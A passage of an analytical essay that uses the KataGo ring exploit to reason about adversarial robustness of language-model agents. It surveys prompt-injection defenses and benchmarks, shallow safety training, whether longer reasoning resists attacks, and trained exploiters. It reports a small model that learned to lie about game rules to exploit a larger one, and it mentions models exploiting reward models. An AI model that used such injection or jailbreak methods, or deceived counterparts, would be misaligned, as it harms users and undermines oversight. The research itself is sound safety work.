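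Penman's method adds a small trained correction to the model's internal states wherever the software has marked text as untrusted. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's separation score from 24.3% to 98.8% and cut the success rate of one set of existing attacks from 99% to 0.5%. Attackers who adapted to the defense did better. An attacker who could only rewrite their own text succeeded on 10.8% of items in another benchmark, compared with 97% against the undefended model. An attacker with access to the parameters succeeded on 72% of 50 items, and adversarial training of the correction lowered that to 14%.

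So changing the architecture makes injection much harder but doesn't eliminate it. As with the transformer Go program, old attacks did badly against the new design, but attacks made for it did much better. The mark identifies where a text came from, but the network still has to learn how to treat text from each source.

These defenses can also make models less capable. When Shilov and colleagues adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, the model made almost no usable tool calls and completed at most about 10% of tasks on any of four agent benchmarks. ASIDE was designed for single exchanges, so the adaptation may be at fault. The attention gates made the model worse at reporting attacks. When asked to flag injected instructions in emails, it caught 3% of them with the gates and 11% without.

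### Whether a complete boundary is possible

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a pessimistic assessment, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that this works because database commands have a formal grammar, which lets a program tell them from data. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such distinction to enforce.

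David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, calls language models "inherently confusable", and recommends using ordinary software to limit the damage. For example, a model that reads email from strangers should have no more privileges than those strangers have. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past the separation of instructions and data inside a model. Part of its case is that attackers kept defeating the defenses built into image classifiers, so the conjecture rests partly on a cause that language models share with vision models.

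Pant and colleagues offer a proof. If $P_T$ and $P_U$ are the distributions of internal representations for trusted and untrusted text, then the lowest possible error rate for guessing the source of a representation is

$$\tfrac12\big(1-\text{TV}(P_T,P_U)\big)$$

when both sources are equally common. TV, the total variation distance, is 1 only if the two distributions don't overlap at all. They prove the overlap for raw embeddings, where a word has the same vector whoever wrote it, but merely assume it for the deeper layers where the model chooses its action. The perfect classifier in the ASIDE experiments suggests that designers can avoid the overlap. The theorem therefore says little about models with a built-in mark, and it explicitly excludes designs that strictly block untrusted text from influencing actions.

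In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give a stronger reason for doubt, one that doesn't depend on architecture. They argue that useful agents have to act on what they read. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The agent should pay if that is true and refuse if it isn't. Marking the email as data, even perfectly, would tell the agent only that the claim came from outside, which it already knew. An attacker can always invent a claim that would justify the action if it were true, and an agent that rejects all such claims will also reject honest ones.

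Their experiments show that current models judge such cases poorly. They wrote pairs of work emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had authorization to reply or merely said that a reply would be fine. The user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have replied to either. Llama-3.3-70B replied to 54% of the first kind and 50% of the second. A version trained to resist prompt injection replied to 88% and 85%, so that training had not taught it the limits of what its user had authorized.

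The argument is informal, but it seems right for claims the agent can't check. A human assistant would be in the same position and would phone the department head. This part of the problem comes from a lack of evidence, which better training can't supply.

### Safety training that fades after the first words

The other explanation specific to language models concerns a different failure, in which a model produces content its developers trained it to refuse. Models first learn to predict huge amounts of text, some of it harmful, and developers add safety training afterwards. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins.

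They compared safety-trained models with the base models they came from. For a harmful request $x$ and a harmful reply $y$, they measured at each position $k$ how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big).$$

The safety-trained and base models differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. In another test, when base models, which had no safety training, were made to begin their replies with an apology and a refusal, the share of harmful replies fell from 69% to 2% for Llama-2-7B and from 85% to 1% for Gemma-7B. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to start a refusal. Once a reply has begun without a refusal, the safety-trained model behaves much more like the base model.

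Qi and colleagues attribute this to gaps in what training covers. People who write example replies almost never start to comply with a harmful request and then stop. When a model learns from feedback on its own replies, it soon refuses from the first word, so it rarely reaches the middle of a harmful reply and receives almost no correction there. Self-play leaves a similar gap when neither copy of a Go program attacks a ring. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason. Under its assumptions, the training signal at later positions starts weak and stays weak from one update to the next.

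The remedy also fits the coverage explanation. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that began badly and then turned into refusals, which extended the effect of safety training further into the reply and made the model more resistant to several common attacks. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), changing the order of the training examples also helped, making the suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strong. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a large difference from the base model throughout the reply.

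*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow, but these results mean developers can change this without a new architecture. The models may even contain much of the information needed for this. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful replies become easier to tell from harmless ones using the model's internal states as a reply goes on, even when the model keeps writing.

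### How much is specific to language

Shallow safety training is mostly a coverage problem, but its gaps have an effect peculiar to language models. KataGo plays badly in situations its training didn't cover, whereas a language model may perform a forbidden task very competently where its safety training has a gap, because it learned the skill before anyone trained it to refuse.

The missing boundary between instructions and data is a separate cause. ASIDE reduced successful injections without training on any attacks, so better coverage of attacks can't explain the improvement. Labeling the source of each input wouldn't help a Go program, whose input already distinguishes its stones from its opponent's, or a classifier that receives only one picture.

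The low attack success rate against the most resistant agent in the 2026 competition suggests that developers can teach a model much of the boundary between instructions and data by training alone, so coverage still matters for prompt injection. If markers separate a web page from the user's request and the model still follows instructions in the page, it has failed to learn what the markers mean, and more varied training could correct that. But when a user has pasted the page into their own message, no markers separate the two, and the developer has to change the input.

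## What extra computation at run time shows about the cause

Go programs and recent language models can both use more computation on a decision without any change to the network. A Go program examines more positions before it moves, and a reasoning model writes out more intermediate steps before it answers. The extra computation should remove failures that come only from too little computation, but it should help only slowly if the network judgments that guide it are wrong.

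### More search against the ring attack

Wang and colleagues let KataGo examine more and more positions per move, while the original adversary kept to 600:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already superhuman at 4,096 visits. It still lost almost three games in four at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

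Even this improvement may overstate how much better KataGo evaluates rings. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies from its network alone, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. An older adversary won all its test games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, which was feasible only at low visit counts. KataGo might also build fewer rings when it searches more.

To avoid these problems, the team's Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. When KataGo searched those positions again, it chose a winning move in two of the ten with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000. So more search does help, but these games came from an older adversary that had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million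 visits and had it search them with 1 billion. It chose a losing move in all five.

### How a wrong estimate misdirects the search

The network both guides the search and scores the positions the search reaches. Suppose KataGo is playing Black and must save a ring of its stones now, but its network gives Black a 99% chance of winning in any position where the ring is intact.

1. The search examines the saving move and a move elsewhere. Both lead to positions with a score of 99%, so most visits go to whichever move the policy prefers.
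2. After the move elsewhere, the search examines White's replies. The policy gives the attacking moves a low probability because the network treats the ring as safe.
3. When the search does try an attacking move, the ring is still on the board and the score stays at 99%. Nothing draws the search further down that line.
4. If the line reaches the capture, the black stones come off the board. The network can judge the resulting position correctly, and the score drops to nearly zero.
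5. The search averages this score with all the misleading ones. It has to return to the line many times, and rule out Black's other defenses, before the move elsewhere looks worse than the saving move.

The selection formula from the first section gives a rough idea of the cost. While all moves have the same average value, the search keeps $\hat\pi(c)/(1+S(c))$ about equal across them, so each move gets visits in proportion to its policy probability. A line of $d$ moves with probabilities $p_1,\ldots,p_d$ then receives its first visit after roughly

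$$N \approx \frac{1}{p_1p_2\cdots p_d}$$

visits in total. If every probability were 0.2, the search would first reach a capture three moves away after 125 visits, six moves away after about 16,000, and eight moves away after about 390,000. Thirteen moves would take over a billion.

An attacker can therefore cancel a large increase in search by completing the trap slightly earlier, as the adversary learned to do late in its training. In 25 of the finished adversary's wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 games that the older adversary played against less search. In the example, two extra moves require 25 times as many visits.

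The adversary's win rate falls slowly as search increases, which is strong evidence that too little computation alone doesn't explain the network's error. It doesn't show why the network's estimate is wrong, because a faulty way of counting liberties and a lack of ring positions in training would distort the search in the same way.

### Longer reasoning in language models

Early results for language models looked much better. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. In one set of tasks, the model had instructions to ignore everything between two tags and solve a math problem. The attacker wrote the text between the tags and tried to make the model give a particular answer, such as 42 or the right answer plus one.

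One attack filled this space with many examples of the wrong behavior. Adding examples made the attack more successful, but for any fixed number, its success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. In one case, o1 detected that all the examples answered 42, identified them as text inside the tags, and correctly multiplied 66 by 53. Longer reasoning also stopped instructions planted in web pages from working in most settings. The models had no adversarial training on these tasks, so much of the weakness does seem to come from answering before identifying which text to ignore, which they could do with more reasoning.

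Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They still succeeded at the highest reasoning level, but needed an average of 22.6 attempts per success, compared with 11.0 at the lowest.

Reasoning did little against some other attacks. A program that reworded harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. It often succeeded by removing any sign of bad intent, and answering the reworded request might not break the rules. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute this to ambiguous rules rather than poor robustness. Attackers who could give the model arbitrary vectors in place of words succeeded nearly every time if they used enough vectors, though ordinary users don't have this access.

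Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. One prompt made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool. But at every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, but difficult cases might also cause both the long reasoning and the failure.

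They list four conditions for a model to respond safely: it can separate the parts of its input, rules exist, it knows them, and it can apply them to unfamiliar cases. They say their results bear only on the last. A model can't work out who wrote a passage by reasoning longer if nothing in the input indicates it.

### Newer results are mixed

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on open models, using Zverev and colleagues' stray-question test. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the planted questions when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, and about 75% when the limit was 16,000. The prompt had told the model not to follow other instructions in the data, and longer reasoning gave it more opportunity to apply that rule. Refusal rates for harmful requests barely changed as the limit rose.

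In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) attacked nine reasoning models over several turns of conversation. Most were more robust than models without reasoning, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports the opposite of the o1 result for refusals. Its measure of how far disturbances weaken a model's alignment rose to 20.8% with 2,048 tokens of reasoning and 33.1% with 4,096.

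Anthropic published prompt-injection rates for the same models with and without reasoning in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards:

| Setting | Opus 4.8, with reasoning | Opus 4.8, without | Opus 5, with reasoning | Opus 5, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 17.44% | 0.56% | 0.41% |
| Graphical interface | 7.14% | 6.21% | 0.54% | 0.39% |
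| Web browser | 31.5% | 17.8% | 3.70% | 4.30% |

Reasoning more than halved the rate for Opus 4.8 in coding but nearly doubled it in the browser. Switching to Opus 5 reduced the rate in every setting, by a factor of between 4 and 43. The coding figures somewhat overstate Opus 5's resistance, because the attacker had trained against earlier models. Still, what the model learned before release seems to matter much more than whether it reasons before acting. An earlier card from Anthropic also reports a benchmark on which reasoning made a model more vulnerable. Given 100 attempts, attackers broke Claude Opus 4.6 in 21.7% of cases with reasoning and 14.8% without, and Anthropic could not explain why.

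### When reasoning pays

Altered images were among the hardest cases for o1. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, note that a set of altered photographs made for another chatbot fooled o1 46% of the time, and still 39% at the longest reasoning tested. They propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra computation protects a model more when its training data resemble the components of the attacked input. The model can then combine familiar parts to follow its instructions on an unfamiliar whole, but it has no sound basis for reasoning if it can't recognize those parts.

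They tested this on three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. One had no adversarial training, one had a little and one had a lot. An attacker with full access to the model altered a picture step by step until the model gave the wrong answer the attacker had chosen about an object's shape, color or texture. As a defense, they put a correct description in the prompt and instructed the model to trust it over the picture. Repeating the description made the model do more computation.

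| Adversarial training | Largest change, out of 255 | Attacker's steps, no description | Attacker's steps, description five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| A little | 16 | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| None | 64 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| A little | 64 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| A lot | 64 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

With changes of up to 16 levels, the attacker never broke the most heavily trained model within 100 steps. As RICH predicts, the models that were already robust gained the most from the extra computation. However, repeating a correct description is an odd substitute for reasoning because it also emphasizes the right answer. At 64 levels, the attack on the most robust model could also visibly turn a ball into a cube, which made the model's "wrong" answer partly correct.

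A test with InternVL 3.5, which does reason at length, is more convincing. McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained only its image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the rest of the model. Thousands of tokens of reasoning made the model significantly more robust to the altered photographs with the retrained encoder, but helped little with the original one. Shown an altered picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times and the original 4 times. The original concluded that the snout was absent and answered incorrectly.

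Another experiment used separate models for seeing and reasoning. Each LLaVA version described an altered picture of an American coot, a black water bird, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet named the subject from the description alone. The ordinary version described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. The most robust version described a black bird, possibly a duck, swimming, and Claude answered "redshank" with little reasoning and "American coot" with more.

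Model size didn't make up for missing training. Asking the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision for written reasoning raised its accuracy on the altered photographs only from 27.0% to 27.5%, compared with a gain of 5 points on the originals. The comparison among the small LLaVA models is weaker evidence because reasoning added 6.5 points for the ordinary version and 9.5 for the lightly trained one, a difference of only six pictures out of 200.

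These results favor the coverage explanation over the idea that models reason too little before answering, because whether the same reasoning helped depended on what the image encoder had been trained on. Non-robust features could still be a cause, since adversarial training also teaches an encoder to stop relying on them, which would improve its descriptions too. A better test would train encoders on different kinds of image alteration of equal strength and check whether reasoning helps only with the kind each encoder was trained on.

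RICH also predicts that search should help KataGo more after it has trained on rings. The evidence is mixed. After the nine rounds of ring training, deeper search almost stopped two of the new adversaries but not the third.

### Where search and reasoning differ

In both Go and language, extra computation makes attacks harder but still relies on what the network learned, so it can't be counted on to correct a bad judgment. Go differs in that its search also applies the exact rules of the game. Ordinary code removes captured stones and counts the final score, so searching a line of play that reaches the capture corrects the network's estimate however wrong it was, and with unlimited search KataGo would play perfectly.

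A language model's reasoning has no such guarantee. The same network writes every step, often with the attacker's text still in its input. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that altered prompts lowered the quality of the reasoning, and that poorer reasoning was associated with wrong answers. Reasoning can still correct mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), researchers inserted up to five wrong continuations into models' reasoning, and the strongest models got over 99% of answers right. But those models understood the problem and could check the inserted errors against it. A model that has misread a picture or mistaken a stranger's request for its user's may have no correct understanding of the problem to check its reasoning against.

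One advantage of reasoning over search is that a single step can state a general rule. Once o1 had inferred that the examples were inside the tags, it could dismiss them all together. KataGo's search has to refute each continuation separately and retains no general rule about rings for the next game.

Reasoning itself can also do harm, whereas KataGo's search can examine a disastrous move without playing it. Some language models call outside tools while they reason, so a planted instruction can take effect before the final answer, as Wu and colleagues demonstrated. They also point out that if each token of visible reasoning has a chance $p$ of revealing a secret, the chance of a leak within $L$ tokens is $1-(1-p)^L$. With $p = 0.0001$, that is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

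## Which explanations carry a Go exploit over to general agents

People who cite the ring attack as a warning about general AI agents, meaning systems that handle many kinds of task, may have any of three conclusions in mind:

1. General agents will have this weakness. They will misjudge something for the same reason that KataGo misjudges rings.
2. General agents will have some weakness that an attacker can find cheaply, whatever causes it.
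3. Robustness will lag behind capability, so that the most capable systems of any period do much worse under attack than their ordinary performance suggests.

The first conclusion requires a shared mechanism. The second requires that finding a weakness take little computation, which is different from the weakness being easy to use. A beginner can carry out the ring attack, but finding it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. In the LessWrong discussion under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one of the researchers recalls that the team considered cancelling the training run after patching KataGo against the passing attack. They continued because they had idle processors, and the adversary started winning a few days later. Few attackers could afford 14% of the training cost of a large language model. Howe and colleagues' attacks on small language models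 needed far less, but that evidence comes from language models rather than Go.

The third conclusion is about a trend, which a single exploit can't establish because it shows a gap at only one time. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind much of the Go research, gives an example of a lag in vision. DensePure, a leading defense in 2022, got 84% of unaltered ImageNet pictures right, which ordinary classifiers had done four years earlier. When it had to guarantee the right answer under changes too small for people to see, its accuracy was 54.6%, below the 62% that the early network AlexNet managed on unaltered pictures in 2012.

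The essay proposes measuring how fast robustness and capability each improve with scale. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between them will widen. In later results, larger language models are not reliably more robust, but they do learn more from each attack they train on.

### What has to be true of the agent

Each explanation of the ring failure carries over only if the general agent meets a certain condition:

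| Explanation of the ring failure | What must hold in the general agent | Does it hold for language-model agents? | What the Go exploit then supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution makes it easy to count liberties twice | It has the same architecture, and its task involves something like a ring | No, they are transformers | The first conclusion, for convolutional systems only |
| Self-play never tests a blind spot that both copies share | Its own play dominates its training | Only in some later stages of training | The second conclusion |
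| The network learned a rule that predicts well but that an attacker can make fail | It relies on such rules, and an attacker can create the cases where they fail | Yes | The second conclusion, except for the cost of the search |
| Stored features interfere with each other | Its features overlap, and an attacker can activate many at once | Probably, if the attacker can choose any text | Very little, because interference explains the ring attack badly |

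The transformer Go program has mostly ruled out convolution as the whole cause of the exploit. If it were the whole cause, the exploit would be a curiosity, as one LessWrong commenter called it. The Go researchers also report that convolutional networks in which each layer covers a larger area handled rings no better. They trained those networks on old KataGo games, so this test was less clean than the one with the transformer.

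The self-play condition is harder to judge. Language models first learn from text people wrote, which contains far more kinds of behavior than two copies of a Go program produce. But researchers now also train them by self-play. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), for example, describes language agents that learn this way to negotiate and to trick each other into saying a secret word.

Self-play can override what a model learned from people, so broad early training does not guarantee that a model will avoid the habits self-play produces. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train several open models on games in which both players do better if they cooperate. In the simplest game, every model started out fairly cooperative and moved toward purely greedy play.

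Even so, self-play doesn't always leave an exploit that is easy to find. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. Opponents trained to exploit saved versions of Solly won an average of about 1.0 per round against an early version, but did worse and worse against later ones. These figures are lower bounds on how exploitable Solly is, and KataGo also looked solid until someone trained a strong enough adversary. Still, Liar's Poker is a far smaller game than Go, and the result fits the idea that self-play leaves exploitable gaps mainly where it can't reach most of the positions that matter.

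The third condition is the easiest to meet. Language models use the style and position of a passage to judge who wrote it, and an attacker can choose the style. Nearly every trained system relies on some rule that fails somewhere, so meeting this condition doesn't tell us how hard the failures are to find. A commenter on LessWrong suggests that failures might be rarer in an agent that learned more exact rules. A human Go player knows, without searching 23 moves ahead, that a group with 23 liberties will beat one with 22 in a race to capture, but Go programs may only approximate such rules.

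Interference could well make language models exploitable, but the evidence for this comes from experiments on vision models and small networks, and the ring attack provides almost no further support. Prompt injection also works partly because language models receive instructions and data mixed together, which has no counterpart in Go. Language-model agents could therefore be exploitable even if none of the explanations in the table applied to them.

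### Go as a favorable case

FAR.AI's main argument is that Go is an unusually good domain for robustness, so if networks fail there, they are likely to fail in harder domains too. The argument doesn't require the failures to have the same cause.

The 2023 essay gives two reasons for expecting Go programs to be hard to exploit. Beating an adversary is the whole task in a zero-sum game, and Go programs also search, which would lead to perfect play if the search were unlimited. Tseng and colleagues add three more reasons. Go programs are much further above human level than vision or language systems, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves each turn, and there is no inherent conflict between playing well in ordinary games and playing well under attack. The defenders also had a clear target, an attack that a beginner can easily be taught to resist.

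In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said that if researchers can't solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there is little near-term prospect of fixing similar problems in chatbots. In the same article, the computer scientist Huan Zhang concluded more cautiously that researchers don't fully understand the systems they build.

Without a common mechanism, the argument depends on ranking the domains correctly and on defenders having tried about equally hard in each. Both assumptions can be challenged. The point of Go is to beat a hostile opponent, but self-play trains a program against a copy of itself, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody designed the original programs for robustness. The attacker has few options on each turn but many over a whole game. Misjudging one group can also lose a game of Go, whereas an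 agent doing office work can often recover from a mistake.

Go networks are also small. A commenter on LessWrong puts KataGo at about 100 million parameters and estimates, using Bubeck and Sellke's theorem on smoothness, that it might need around a thousand times as many to lose most of its vulnerability. That estimate is little more than a guess, because it assumes that Go is about as hard as classifying ImageNet pictures and that the theorem's conditions hold. But if it is even roughly right, their size gives large general models an advantage over KataGo.

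Defenders have not tried equally hard either. KataGo is a community project whose developers devoted very little of its training to rings, while the companies behind language models now work hard to train them against prompt injection. Attack success rates against the best agents have fallen low in some settings, although persistent attackers still get through. Gleave's prediction therefore looks right about eliminating the problem but too pessimistic about reducing it. The favorable-case argument still gives some reason to expect weaknesses in general agents, but less than it first seems to, because Go is favorable in some ways and unfavorable in others.

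### The 2023 forecast

The essay also gave probabilities for when researchers would solve adversarial robustness relative to transformative AI, meaning roughly AI on which a large part of the world economy depends:

| Outcome | Probability given in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Solved before transformative AI | 20% |
| Solved after transformative AI | 45% |
| Never solved | 35% |

The essay considers the problem solved if attackers cannot, in practice, exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. By this undemanding standard, the problem would be solved even if an attacker could always trick a system into giving up 10% more in a trade, or could briefly divert most of its resources.

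The largest figure, 45%, partly reflects a comparison with cryptography. Codebreakers defeated ciphers repeatedly for decades. The American standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its 2001 successor had not been broken when the essay appeared. Defense may therefore be possible even after a long record of failures. The comparison is somewhat optimistic, because a cipher has an exact specification, while nobody can write down the right action for every situation a general agent might meet.

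As of December 2026, none of the three outcomes has clearly happened. The essay based its 20% estimate on the chance of a sudden insight and on gradual progress alongside capability. Gradual progress looks more promising than it did, since targeted training has made agents much harder to attack. But the essay also considered a solution within a decade unlikely, and AI has since advanced so fast that there may be less time than the essay assumed. The first change favors a higher estimate and the second a lower one, and 20% still seems reasonable.

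### Exploiters trained against language models

Piche and colleagues have since tested language models more directly, by training an opponent to exploit one. They used a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins each round. Each player receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each player sends one message, then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. The players see both hands and both claims before the next round.

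If both players always claim everything, each gets five coins per round. These are worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If they instead tell the truth and leave all the coins to the player who values them more, the average rises to 50. A trusting player can earn a lot, but only with an honest partner.

Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to maximize its own reward against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which was frozen and set to low reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the small model started to exploit the large one, and the difference in their rewards kept growing. One of its tactics was lying about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it wrote that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS should claim fewer, and GPT-OSS went along. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning,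 gave a similar result.

Here, as in the Go experiment, a weaker system learned to beat a frozen, stronger one by training against it. This is good evidence for the second conclusion and doesn't depend on any analogy with Go. The main limitation is the low reasoning setting, since a model that reasoned longer might have noticed that the claim about scissors was false.

In the same study, Piche and colleagues also tested a defense. They trained other agents with Advantage Alignment, which rewards an agent for helping its opponent when things have gone well for the agent and for hurting the opponent when they have gone badly. New exploiters trained against these agents learned to cooperate because cooperation earned them the most. The agents still lost slightly to purely greedy opponents, earning 26.2 per round to the opponents' 30.0, but agents trained only to cooperate did far worse, earning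 17.5 to their opponents' 50.6. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and the defense hasn't yet faced repeated rounds of new attacks like those that broke KataGo's defenses.

An exploiter doesn't always need training. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six recent models on a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two players' choices match and the other wins if they differ. One of the matching player's prizes was up to eight times the base prize. Perfect play requires that player to choose each option half the time, however large the prize. With the largest prize, the models in 95% to 99.7% of replies chose the option that could win it.

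If a model always chooses that option, an opponent who knows this can mismatch every time and earn $2u$ per game instead of the $1.5u$ expected under perfect play. The model earns only $u$ instead of $1.875u$ and never wins the big prize. In many of the replies Foster read, the model worked out the right probabilities and then justified picking one option anyway.

A random-number tool helped the models that used it. Foster then chose the opponent's best response from half of each model's replies and tested it on the other half. The opponent gained about 4% to 14% against Qwen3.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3.5, but no detectable amount against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Losses of this size are close to what would be tolerable by the FAR.AI essay's standard, so they show that the models are exploitable but not that the consequences are serious.

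Negotiation may offer another easily exploited weakness. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model negotiators could infer what the other side wanted but often failed to use that information, and that opening offers largely determined the final deals. An opponent could try to profit just by opening with an extreme offer, although the researchers did not train one to do so.

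Training helps here too. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained 30-billion-parameter buyer still got favorable deals when sellers begged, insulted it or refused to compromise, while untrained models did much worse. But those sellers were following a prompt and weren't learning the buyer's weaknesses.

### Exploits and inconsistent preferences

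Decision theorists often use "exploitable" in a different sense, to describe an agent whose inconsistent preferences let others take its money. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent for each swap to a preferred fruit. A trader can sell this person three swaps that end with the original fruit, leaving them three cents poorer. Economists call this a money pump.

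KataGo has no such inconsistency. Its training and search both optimize only for winning, and it loses because it misjudges its chances. GPT-OSS lost coins because it accepted a false claim about the rules. The models in Foster's game lost because they were predictable, and a player who always chooses rock can lose the same way even with consistent preferences.

Even if advanced agents come to have consistent preferences because agents with inconsistent ones lose resources, that is no reason to expect them to resist something like the ring attack. A successful exploit also does not show that an agent's preferences are inconsistent.

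Some of Foster's results look closer to inconsistency. When Qwen3.8 answered without reasoning, it chose an option 29 percentage points less often when it was labelled J than when it was labelled F. But a player who doesn't know what the opponent will do may have no reason to prefer either option, and can then choose by label without being inconsistent. A better test would be whether the model pays to switch from one option to the other and then pays again to switch back.

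### How agents differ from a frozen Go program

Wang's adversary could query a frozen copy of KataGo's network without limit. A commenter under the LessWrong post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* compares this to having a simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Someone who queried the simulator millions of times might find a way to win, but it would be doubtful that this counted as beating Carlsen. This is a fair objection to comparing KataGo's robustness with a human's, since nobody can practice against a frozen copy of a person.

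The attacker's need for access to the target is less reassuring for AI agents, because anyone can download an open model and companies sell access to the others. Limits on use make attacks harder, but an attacker can practice on a similar system. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about the adversary's occasional wins against programs it had never trained on. Prompt injections often transfer between language models as well.

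Another difference is that KataGo learned only from Go, mostly from its own games, while a language model has read about fraud, manipulation and probably the ring attack itself. Broad training should fill many gaps, but a model can still fail to use what it knows in a situation an attacker has chosen. GPT-OSS had surely read that rock beats scissors, yet it conceded to an opponent who wrote the opposite.

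A general agent might also notice when an opponent is exploiting it. KataGo has no way to infer this from an opponent who plays like a beginner yet keeps surrounding one large group. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that track an opponent's behavior over time. Piche's bargaining game shows that agents can use such evidence but don't always do so. The game revealed each round's hands and claims, so GPT-OSS had evidence of its opponent's greed but still kept losing. The agents trained to reciprocate used the same kind of evidence to punish greedy claims, and went back to cooperating when the opponent did.

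The best of these replies is that developers can update agents. According to *Human games*, a page on the Go project's website, the adversary transfers poorly even to other versions of KataGo. An experienced Go player on LessWrong thinks the adversary has memorized the habits of one network. It often blunders after reaching a winning position, because the network it trained against rarely takes advantage of those mistakes. Another commenter concludes that AI systems that keep retraining themselves would be hard to attack, because they would change before an attacker could finish a slow search.

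Updating an agent defeats old attacks, but KataGo's updates didn't remove the underlying weakness, and retraining the adversary took much less compute than training KataGo. Human players also use a more general form of the attack than the adversary does, so their version depends less on one network's quirks. How well updates protect an agent therefore depends on whether they come faster than new attacks and whether each one fixes the general fault or only the latest example of it.

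An agent that learns from its opponents also gives them some control over what it learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that one language-model agent could steer another's learning, in some games toward behavior that the first agent could exploit. The study used one small model and games with two choices per player, so it shows only that the risk exists.

The same disagreement comes up over training. Developers often train a model on scores from a helper model that predicts human ratings, and the model in training may learn to exploit the helper. A LessWrong commenter argues that this is mostly harmless because people keep rating new outputs, which corrects the helper. If so, poor robustness only means developers need more human ratings.

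One of the Go researchers largely accepts this for the simplest kind of training, but adds that the number of ratings needed could grow exponentially and that people can't correct the helper once the outputs are too complex to judge. KataGo needed new examples for one variety of ring after another, which makes the worry about the number of ratings plausible.

### How much the forecast should move

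A calculation shows how belief in each explanation affects the forecast. Suppose someone has the credences below in four explanations of the ring attack, treats them as the only possibilities, and then learns that the attack also works on a transformer trained from scratch. All the numbers are illustrative.

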